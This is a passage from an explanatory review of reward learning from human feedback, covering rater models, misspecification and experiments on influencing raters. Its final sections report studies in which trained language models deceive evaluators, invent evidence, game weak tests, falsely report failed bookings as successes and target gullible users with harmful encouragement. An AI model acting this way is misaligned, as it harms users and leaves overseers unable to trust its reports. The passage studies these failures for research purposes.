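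*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares types of feedback by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how often a path crosses lava, and measures ambiguity by the volume of the set of weights that fit the feedback. It proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller set than unlimited demonstrations. A demonstration shows only that the chosen path is at least as good as others from the same starting point, whereas people can compare any two paths, including two bad ones.

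The proof covers one environment and assumes that demonstrators always choose the best path and raters never make mistakes. These conditions favour comparisons, because demonstrators who follow the softmax rule also reveal how strong their preferences are, which noiseless comparisons may not. The proof also assumes that people compare paths by their total reward.

With little data, the order can reverse. In one grid world, with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible reward weights. A comparison gives one inequality on the weights, while a demonstration gives one for every alternative action in every state along its path. Which paths are compared also matters. In a grid with lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths seldom differed in how much lava they crossed, so comparisons were less useful than stop signals, which people tended to give just before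 the lava.

Demonstrations lose some of this advantage if the demonstrator is unreliable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues find in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very inconsistently, even if they are equally inconsistent in both. These results suggest measuring people's consistency before choosing which to ask for, rather than always starting with demonstrations.

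### Judging a clip by regret

With σ at 1, people who judge one-step clips by summed reward prefer going to staying 27 per cent of the time under the hard-trip reward and 50 per cent under the easy-trip reward. But they may instead ask themselves which clip shows the better decision. In the regret model, people prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best they could have done. Regret in this sense is a calculated shortfall and doesn't require anyone to feel sorry:

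regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

Here Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then always choosing the best action, and V*(s) is the value of the best action in s. For a longer clip, the model adds up the regret of each step.

At home, going has a value of 2/3 and staying in has a value of 1/3, so going has no regret and staying in has a regret of 1/3. The chance of preferring the clip of going is therefore

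1 / (1 + exp(−1/3)) = 58%

The action values are the same under the easy-trip reward, so the answer is again 58 per cent. (The softmax chooser described earlier set out on 53 per cent of evenings because that calculation also allowed for inconsistency on later evenings.)

The same thing happens with any shaping, because regret depends only on differences between action values. Comparing clips from different states doesn't help either. Returning home is the only action available at the gym, so it has no regret, and the person should prefer it to staying at home 58 per cent of the time under both rewards.

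If people answer by regret, a learner can work out the regret of every action from unlimited comparisons, because the best action in each state has a regret of zero. Softmax choices reveal the same numbers, so the comparisons leave exactly the same shaping and redistribution open as behaviour does. The sceptic is right in this case, even though people answer honestly and the learner knows exactly how they answer.

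Bradley Knox and co-authors proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2024). They prove that if a person compares options by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function equivalent to the person's own, meaning that both have the same optimal policies. The hard-trip and easy-trip rewards are equivalent as long as the bus service doesn't change. The theorem therefore guarantees good decisions in the environment where people gave their answers, but it doesn't establish whether they dislike the bus.

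They also prove that comparisons based on summed reward lack this guarantee in some settings. For example, when all the clips have the same length, adding a point to every step changes no comparison, but in a task that can end early, the extra points would reward a machine for taking as long as possible. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people compare clips of different lengths.

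Knox and co-authors then collected comparisons from people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. This is evidence that people consider more than the rewards in the clip itself. But knowing the rules made it easier for the participants to recognise a good decision, and raters often know much less about what they are judging.

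A learner that assumes people answer by summed reward will misread answers based on regret. In the gym example, it would conclude that staying in is worth −1/3 and that going and returning are both worth 0. A machine using these values would make the right choice when the bus service is good. If the buses stopped running, it would still send the person to the bus stop every evening, because it values going at 0 and staying in at −1/3.

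Even a learner that knows people answer by regret can infer the wrong reward when their beliefs are mistaken. Suppose the bus now arrives one time in five, but the person hasn't noticed. They still think going is better by 1/3, and answer accordingly. A learner that knows about the bus, and takes a gym session to be worth 3 and staying in to be worth 0, can explain the answers only by concluding that the person values the ride itself at about +0.07, so it mistakes a false belief about the bus for a liking for the ride.

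### Separating the clip from what comes next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that treats beliefs separately. People add up the rewards in the clip and then add their own estimate of what will follow:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁,a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the last state in the clip and V is the value the person puts on being there, whether or not they are right. This sum is called the bootstrapped return in reinforcement learning. The learner estimates r and V together from the comparisons and does not have to work out how V depends on the person's beliefs.

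The bootstrapped model might be useful in chess, for example. Someone who only wants to win will usually prefer a clip in which their side captures the queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. A learner that assumes summed reward may conclude that they value capturing queens in itself, and then train a machine that takes queens even when doing so loses the game. With the bootstrapped model, the learner can attribute the preference to the position after the capture.

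In the gym example, later rewards count for half, so the score of a single step is r plus half the value of the state where it ends. If the person's estimates are accurate, the three models give these chances of preferring the first clip:

| How people judge clips | Going over staying, hard trip | Going over staying, easy trip | Returning over staying, hard trip | Returning over staying, easy trip |
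|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 27% | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| Regret | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Bootstrapped return | 58% | 58% | 95% | 73% |

With the bootstrapped model, comparing going to the gym with staying home does not distinguish the two rewards, because the person also counts the gym session they expect to follow. Comparing returning home with staying home does distinguish them, because both clips end at home and whatever the person expects to happen next counts equally for both.

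When two clips end in the same place, the value of what happens afterwards cancels, even if the person is wrong about the future. Two people might share the hard-trip reward, but one thinks the bus always comes and the other knows it has become unreliable. Shown a clip of a successful trip, the first prefers it to staying at home 58 per cent of the time. The second does so 62 per cent of the time, because they have less to look forward to at home. Both prefer returning to staying 95 per cent of the time, because those clips end in the same place and so their beliefs about the bus don't affect the comparison.

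Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences about the long run. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future they imagine following from it, and that this imagined future eventually stops depending on where it started. If r and V then fit all the person's preferences between clips, r is the right reward for judging the long run, whatever future the person imagines.

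Another test of the method used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from each. When the two short clips in each comparison ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the gap between the lowest and highest rewards. It learned faster from pairs that ended in the same state, especially when the simulated people cared a great deal about what came next.

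The bootstrapped model includes summed reward as the special case in which V is zero everywhere, so a learner that uses it can cope with either kind of answer. Marklund and Van Roy summarise which learners end up with a usable reward when the data are unlimited:

| How people answer | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
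| By regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, a usable reward only has to rank policies correctly in the actual environment, so a learner that has one may still be wrong about a new bus service.

Under the bootstrapped model, how far comparisons narrow the reward also depends on which clips people compare. Suppose both clips in every pair start in the same state and the environment is deterministic. A learner could then add any shaping to r and subtract h from V, and the scores of both clips would change by the same amount. The hard-trip and easy-trip rewards would again fit equally well. Comparing returning with staying avoids this because one clip starts at the gym and the other at home. Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two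 replies to the same request, so both replies start in the same state.

Using a model broad enough to cover every kind of answer doesn't make a learner safe either. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the clip's first state, which would let their model represent regret too. But the learner could then offset any shaping of r by adding h to that term, whichever clips it showed. A model that allows for regret must therefore leave open whatever regret leaves open, unless evidence other than the comparisons shows that people don't answer according to regret.

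The model also assumes that people can see from the clip how well things went. If a failure is not visible in the clip, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the missing error message, people's mistaken beliefs are about the clip itself and do not cancel out in the comparison.

### When people can't say which is better

All three models assume that either one option is better or the two are equal. But someone choosing between an evening at the gym and an evening with friends may find the first better for health and the second better for company, and have no way to weigh health against company. When people report that they can't rank two options, developers often discard the answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats such answers as information about where a person's aims conflict.

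In one model, each option has a separate score for each aim, and people can prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equal or call them incomparable. They are more likely to call them incomparable when the difference in score varies more from one aim to another. Suppose an evening of exercise is 3 points better than another evening for health and 3 points worse for company. These differences sum to zero, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split, as it would for two identical evenings. If people can also call the evenings incomparable, their answers can distinguish the two cases.

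The result is a reward with several components but no relative weights for combining them. A machine can use it to discard options that are worse in every respect, but someone still has to choose among the rest. The designer must also know in advance how many aims people have. That is plausible for a self-driving car that has to balance speed and safety, but much less plausible for a person's life.

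### How wrong a reporting model can be

No model will describe people exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which errors in the model a learner can tolerate. Its results concern choices, but they also apply to comparisons made by regret, because these carry the same information as choices.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the learner needs to get right. A learner that assumes the softmax rule can still find the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. If a person picks the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, whether the choice is between two teas or two jobs, the learner will infer a difference in value of 0.4σ in both cases. It will identify the better option but misjudge how much the person cares.

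If the learner has to rank every policy correctly, it can be wrong only about σ, because that error just rescales the reward. Any other departure from the softmax rule may put some policies in the wrong order. A learner that assumes people always choose the best action can't tolerate any error in that assumption, by either standard.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. In the gym example with h(gym) = 100, going is worth 49 and returning −97. With the correct discount factor of 0.5, a trip is worth 49 − 48.5 = 0.5, just as under the hard-trip reward, so this reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly. If the machine uses a discount factor of 0.51, the trip is worth 49 − 49.47 = −0.47, and the machine keeps the person at home.

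Few learners would settle on 49 and −97 when smaller numbers fit as well. The theorem shows that the behaviour doesn't rule them out, so a learner's safety depends on what leads it to choose smaller numbers. A similar result says that a tiny error in measuring the policy can produce a completely wrong reward. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. If someone chooses the gym 50.2 per cent of the time and the learner records 49.8, it will infer the opposite preference, though the choice matters little to the person. Skalse and Abate accept that such cases may be unlikely in practice, and discuss excluding them.

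In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan show that small biases in behaviour, if deliberately constructed, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also find conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so that improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward. People's biases are not designed to mislead a learner, which is a reason to hope that these conditions hold in practice, but they need to be checked for each task.

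Misjudging σ is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they assume unlimited data. With only a few answers, σ determines how much a single slip counts. Suppose someone once picks a clip that is 2 points worse by their own reward. A rival reward under which that clip is 2 points better makes this answer e^(2/σ) times as likely as the true reward does. This factor is about 7 if the learner assumes σ is 1, which a few correct answers can outweigh, but about 22,000 if it assumes σ is 0.2.

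Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. Assuming that people were more consistent than they were led to much worse rewards, while assuming they were less consistent did little harm. If people never make mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever σ the learner assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little when the right value is unknown.

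A better remedy is to measure σ. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and estimated how consistently the feedback followed the rewards. Using this estimate made later inferences much more accurate when people were very inconsistent. It also helped with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, and in a study with real people. But this calibration assumes that people are as consistent when pursuing a goal they were given as when reporting their own, and someone may follow a scoring rule carefully while being unsure how much they enjoy the gym.

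Measuring σ does not show whether people answer by summed reward or by regret, because both models can fit the single comparison of going with staying. Someone who prefers going 58 per cent of the time may be judging by regret under either reward, or by summed reward with a ride worth 1/3. More varied comparisons can rule out some of these explanations, as comparing returning with staying does, but they can only distinguish between models the researcher thought to include.

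### Decisions that do not need a single reward

A learner can often act well without knowing which reward is right. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of an ambiguity if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Softmax choices can't rule out changes to the reward by shaping or redistribution, but neither affects how policies rank in the environment where the choices were made, so if the best plan is too expensive, the learner can safely recommend the next best. Someone who always takes the best action reveals less. The learner can copy their policy, but if that policy becomes unavailable, their past choices may not show which of the others they would prefer.

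These guarantees no longer hold when the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned from choices in one environment may rank policies in the worst possible way in another, even if the environments differ only slightly. The result is this bad partly because the reward can depend on where a step leads. If the bus has always come, the data don't show the reward for waiting for one that doesn't, so a learner could assign it any value. Assuming that an attempt is worth the same whether or not it succeeds prevents this, but shaping can still cause errors, as with the easy-trip reward.

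For a particular decision, the learner can check every reward that remains. Suppose the bus becomes unreliable and the person has said only that the ride is worse than an evening at home, which this calculation treats as a comparison by summed reward. Let x be the value of the ride, with staying in worth 0. Their past behaviour shows that a complete trip is worth 0.5, so the return must be worth 1 − 2x. With a one in five chance of arriving, an attempt is worth

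x + 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − 2x) = 0.8x + 0.1

This is negative whenever x is below −0.125, so the person should stay in if the ride's unpleasantness outweighs a quarter of the value of a complete trip. The learner needs the answer to one more question, about whether the ride is only slightly unpleasant. It doesn't need to distinguish a ride worth −1 from one worth −2, because the person should stay in either way.

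If the machine can't ask, it can compare the worst outcome of each choice. Keeping the person at home loses them at most 0.18 points over all future evenings, when the ride is barely unpleasant. Sending them out every evening loses them 1.27 points if the hard-trip reward is right, and more if the ride is even worse. Staying in is safer, though the person might reasonably prefer a machine that asks.

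## Experiments on how far raters' answers can be shifted

When someone compares a clip of setting out for the gym with a clip of staying in, their answer shows whether they mind the bus ride only if they judge the events shown in the clips. If they judge by regret, the hard-trip and easy-trip rewards lead to the same answers. An interviewer might get the more useful kind of answer by asking for it. But if answers shift that easily, a system that learns from them may shift them too, and its developers may mistake the change for better performance.

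### Steering people towards a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and co-authors tried to make people judge clips by a chosen rule. They taught online participants a game in which a van drives around a grid. Most moves lose a point, collecting a coin earns a point, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. The participants then compared pairs of clips of the van driving, usually three moves long. Since everyone had learned the same points, the researchers could calculate which clip had the higher summed reward and which had the lower regret, and count how often people's answers agreed with each rule.

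The researchers ran three studies. In the first, 39 people saw each drive's summed reward on the screen, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither, but nobody told them to use the figures. In the second, ten people learned to calculate summed reward, ten learned to calculate regret and ten learned only the game. The first two groups practised with feedback, and the researchers then asked them which drive did better by the rule they had learned. In the third, with nine people per group, only the question differed between groups. The control group said which path they preferred, another group said which had "better immediate outcomes", and the last said which "reflects better decision-making".

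The table compares each control group with the group that the researchers steered towards the relevant rule. It includes a follow-up in which people learned a rule in the van game and then applied it in a new game about a spaceship.

| What the researchers changed | Agreement with summed reward, control → steered | Agreement with regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
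| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, raters' answers matched regret more often than summed reward. Ordinary preference questions therefore seem to produce many answers that cannot be used to distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted agreement with summed reward by about ten percentage points. In the gym-goer's comparison, a shift that large would cover almost half the gap between the 27 per cent expected under the hard-trip reward and the 50 per cent expected under the easy-trip reward.

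A new wording can also have an unintended effect. In another follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would follow a rule that considered both the points so far and where the van had ended up. In one statistical test, the answers showed no clear shift towards that rule but a significant shift towards regret, which was a different rule in this version of the game.

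The results are less certain than they look in the table. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the main tests treat these as independent, which exaggerates the evidence from groups of nine or ten people. In the wording study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training study, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 18 or 19 from the summed-reward group, but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed before the training had any effect. The first study had many more people, but its groups judged different pairs of drives.

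### Better answers and better rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned reward functions from the answers and checked how often a machine using them drove almost as well as possible. Showing people the figures generally helped. Training them to use regret also helped, as did both new questions in the original game. Training people to use summed reward made their answers follow that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

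The researchers blame the choice of drives. Comparing drives of equal length can't show whether every move is worth an extra point, and the random selection left out some of the useful pairs in which one drive finishes early. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of drives that reached the destination early with drives that did not finish, the summed-reward method improved for every group. So even if people answer by the assumed rule, their answers can't identify the reward function when the questions don't distinguish between the remaining candidates.

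Good driving in the same game is also a limited test, because a learner could pass it with a reward that fails when conditions change, as the easy-trip reward does. To find out which reward is right, the researchers would have to change the game after the learner has learned its reward, without giving it new answers.

These experiments suggest deliberately collecting answers under more than one rule for judging. Someone judging a lottery by its outcomes can report that winning is better than losing, while someone judging the decision can report that buying the ticket was unwise. A learner can use both answers if the data record which question each person answered. If it treats the two questions as one, it may infer that people dislike winning money.

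### Whether only the answers changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. They argue that if the groups differed only because some had learned the points better, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best. In the three main studies, each rule instead best fitted the group they had steered towards it. They accept that some participants may also have learned more about the game, but expect this effect to be small.

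This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but it does not show that what people wanted stayed the same. That claim is easy to believe here, because the "reward function" in the experiment is a set of points that the researchers taught, and nobody had to say how much they cared about coins or sheep. People can learn a new way to compare paths by their points without changing what they want from life. Some evidence also supports the claim. After the training study, people rated how often they agreed that the rule they had learned picked the better path, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward, so some people were apparently answering by a rule they only partly accepted.

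For personal values, testing the claim requires separating a question's immediate effect on answers from any lasting effect. Researchers could randomly assign gym-goers to answer a question about either immediate outcomes or good decisions. A week later, they could ask everyone the same neutral question and offer each person a real choice between a free taxi to the gym and something else of similar value. If the original wording changed only the first answers, the two groups should respond alike. A lasting difference would show that the question had changed something more, though that could be what people believed about the journey rather than how much they minded it.

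The test would miss any effect that both wordings share. It also assumes that people had a view of the journey before anyone asked.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

Raters may also prefer one clip to another because of what they expect the machine to do next. Someone comparing two cars might choose the slower one because they value safety, or because they think that car would crash if it went faster. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing such expectations changes people's preferences.

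The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One watched a simulated car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed driving that saved time but left less room for error, and the other showed more cautious driving. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after quality checks, and randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. They used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

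People who had seen the crashes gave significantly more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes has about a 65% chance of being the more cautious, assuming no ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell which video had more effect. Overall, this is moderate evidence that a short video can shift preferences.

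It is also unclear why the video changed people's answers. In their written comments, people who had seen the crashes described the car as less capable, so the video probably changed their beliefs about the car. It may also have made crashes more vivid and led people to give safety more weight. To separate these effects, Dandekar and colleagues could have shown some participants a crash involving a different car and explained that the car they were judging did not share its faults.

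Influence may improve the answers in this case, because people can be right or wrong about the car's ability. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often a machine moved at random and how often its artificial raters assumed it did. A machine that never moved at random scored 7.9 points when the raters assumed this, and 3.5 when they assumed it moved at random one time in ten. But a machine that did move at random one time in ten scored higher when the raters wrongly assumed it never did (3.1 points) than when they assumed the correct rate (1.5 points).

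Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour during training. This should help if people are willing to revise their beliefs, but it also lets the designers choose which successes and failures raters see. The safest way to infer values would be to ask raters how well they expect the system to perform as well as which clip they prefer. A preference for the slow clip is weaker evidence of how much a rater values safety if the rater expects a crash than if they expect perfect driving.

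### Approval and correctness

Training's influence on raters' answers is easiest to measure when the question they are asked has a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval of language models with the models' correctness, before and after training on feedback. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs.

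Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether a response came from before or after the training, and both earned more for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Other people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and a larger set of tests determined whether the programs worked.

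Training raised approval in all three comparisons but barely changed correctness:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong responses that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
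| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second comparison, raters made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

Unless we know which answers are correct, a rise in approval doesn't tell us whether a model has improved or its raters have become easier to fool. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct both before and after training, and raters accept 80 per cent of the correct ones throughout. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 45 to 70 per cent, overall approval rises from 66 to 76 per cent, although the answers are no better. Approval would rise by the same amount if raters still accepted 45 per cent of wrong answers but the number of correct answers increased from 60 to about 89.

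Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models won approval. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after the training, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead of approval, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

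The conditions favoured persuasion, however. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens long, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming model's reward came from two simple tests rather than directly from people. The researchers chose these tests because raters seemed to check programs in a similar way.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts more serious doubt on the results. They reported major bugs in the code that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products people use. But until someone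 repeats the other experiments with corrected training, we should not use the figures in the table to estimate how much ordinary feedback training misleads raters. The method of comparing approval with known answers remains useful.

### Flattering the users who reward it

Micah Carroll, one of those reviewers, had also studied influence from users' own ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. Depending on the conversation, these users described a harmful temptation and wanted encouragement, asked for advice about trying something harmful, asked political questions or tried to book a trip.

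The main model in the experiment had already been safety-trained and at first gave mostly acceptable replies. Within a few rounds of further training, it encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The booking case resembles Lang and colleagues' example of a hidden installation error, because the user could not see that the booking tool had failed. Other models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

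Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations responsive to harmful encouragement. The model still learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them harmful replies, while replying appropriately to almost everyone else. The descriptions didn't have to say that these users were gullible, because other differences were enough to identify them.

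Such narrow influence would be hard to notice in a company's average ratings. If approval among those users rose from 20 to 90 per cent and nothing else changed, overall approval would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two of these users on average, and about 13 per cent of such samples would include none. Developers would need to look separately at the people most likely to reward bad advice, which requires some idea of who they are.

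The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and of agreeing too readily with users. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm but improved some test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it usually presented the harmful replies as good for the user.

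Williams and colleagues knew whether a booking had failed and which users they had designed to reward harmful replies. In most other cases they relied on a language model to judge harm. Their experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but it included no real users, so it cannot show how common such people are. They argue that even a small minority would matter, and that stronger training methods would probably make the influence more effective. Paid raters might be somewhat harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

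### When nobody has the answer key

Unlike the reading questions, questions about people's values usually have no known answers. If someone approves of advice about how to spend their evenings, nobody can look up whether the advice served their true reward function. A correction based on influence measured on factual questions would work for questions of value only if persuasion were equally strong in both, and there is little reason to expect that. People may be harder to sway about their own tastes because they know them better than the contents of a long passage, or they may be easier to sway because they have nothing to check the advice against.

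The size of that correction can determine whether a system appears to have improved. In the earlier example on influence, approval rose from 50 to 80 per cent, or by 1.39 in log-odds, and independent checks attributed 0.98 of this to influence. Suppose those checks covered factual answers, and approval of personal advice then rises by the same amount. The ratings of the advice are consistent with influence being weaker or stronger than it was for factual answers. If it is half as strong, the quality of the advice has improved by 0.90 in log-odds, but if it is 1.5 times as strong, quality has fallen by 0.08.

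Random assignment can still reveal influence when no correct answer exists. Dandekar and colleagues showed that two videos led to different answers about speed and safety without knowing the right balance between them. They could not learn from the comparison which group's answers were closer to what people valued. If 70 per cent of people prefer an evening at the gym when a question is worded one way and 60 per cent when it is worded another, a learner has some reason to recommend the gym under either wording. If the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the wording reverses the recommendation.

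Researchers can make more progress by checking the facts that people's reports depend on. They can tell a traveller that the booking failed before asking for a rating, or show a rater how often a car crashes. The traveller's rating will then probably be a better guide to whether the assistant was helpful, and researchers don't have to decide how much the traveller ought to value the trip.

Facts will not settle every case, because a user may know the risks of a drug, still want to take it, and approve of an assistant that encourages them. Williams and colleagues count the encouragement as harmful, and most people would agree. But that judgement depends on a view of what is good for the user, and more ratings from the same user could not prove or disprove that view.
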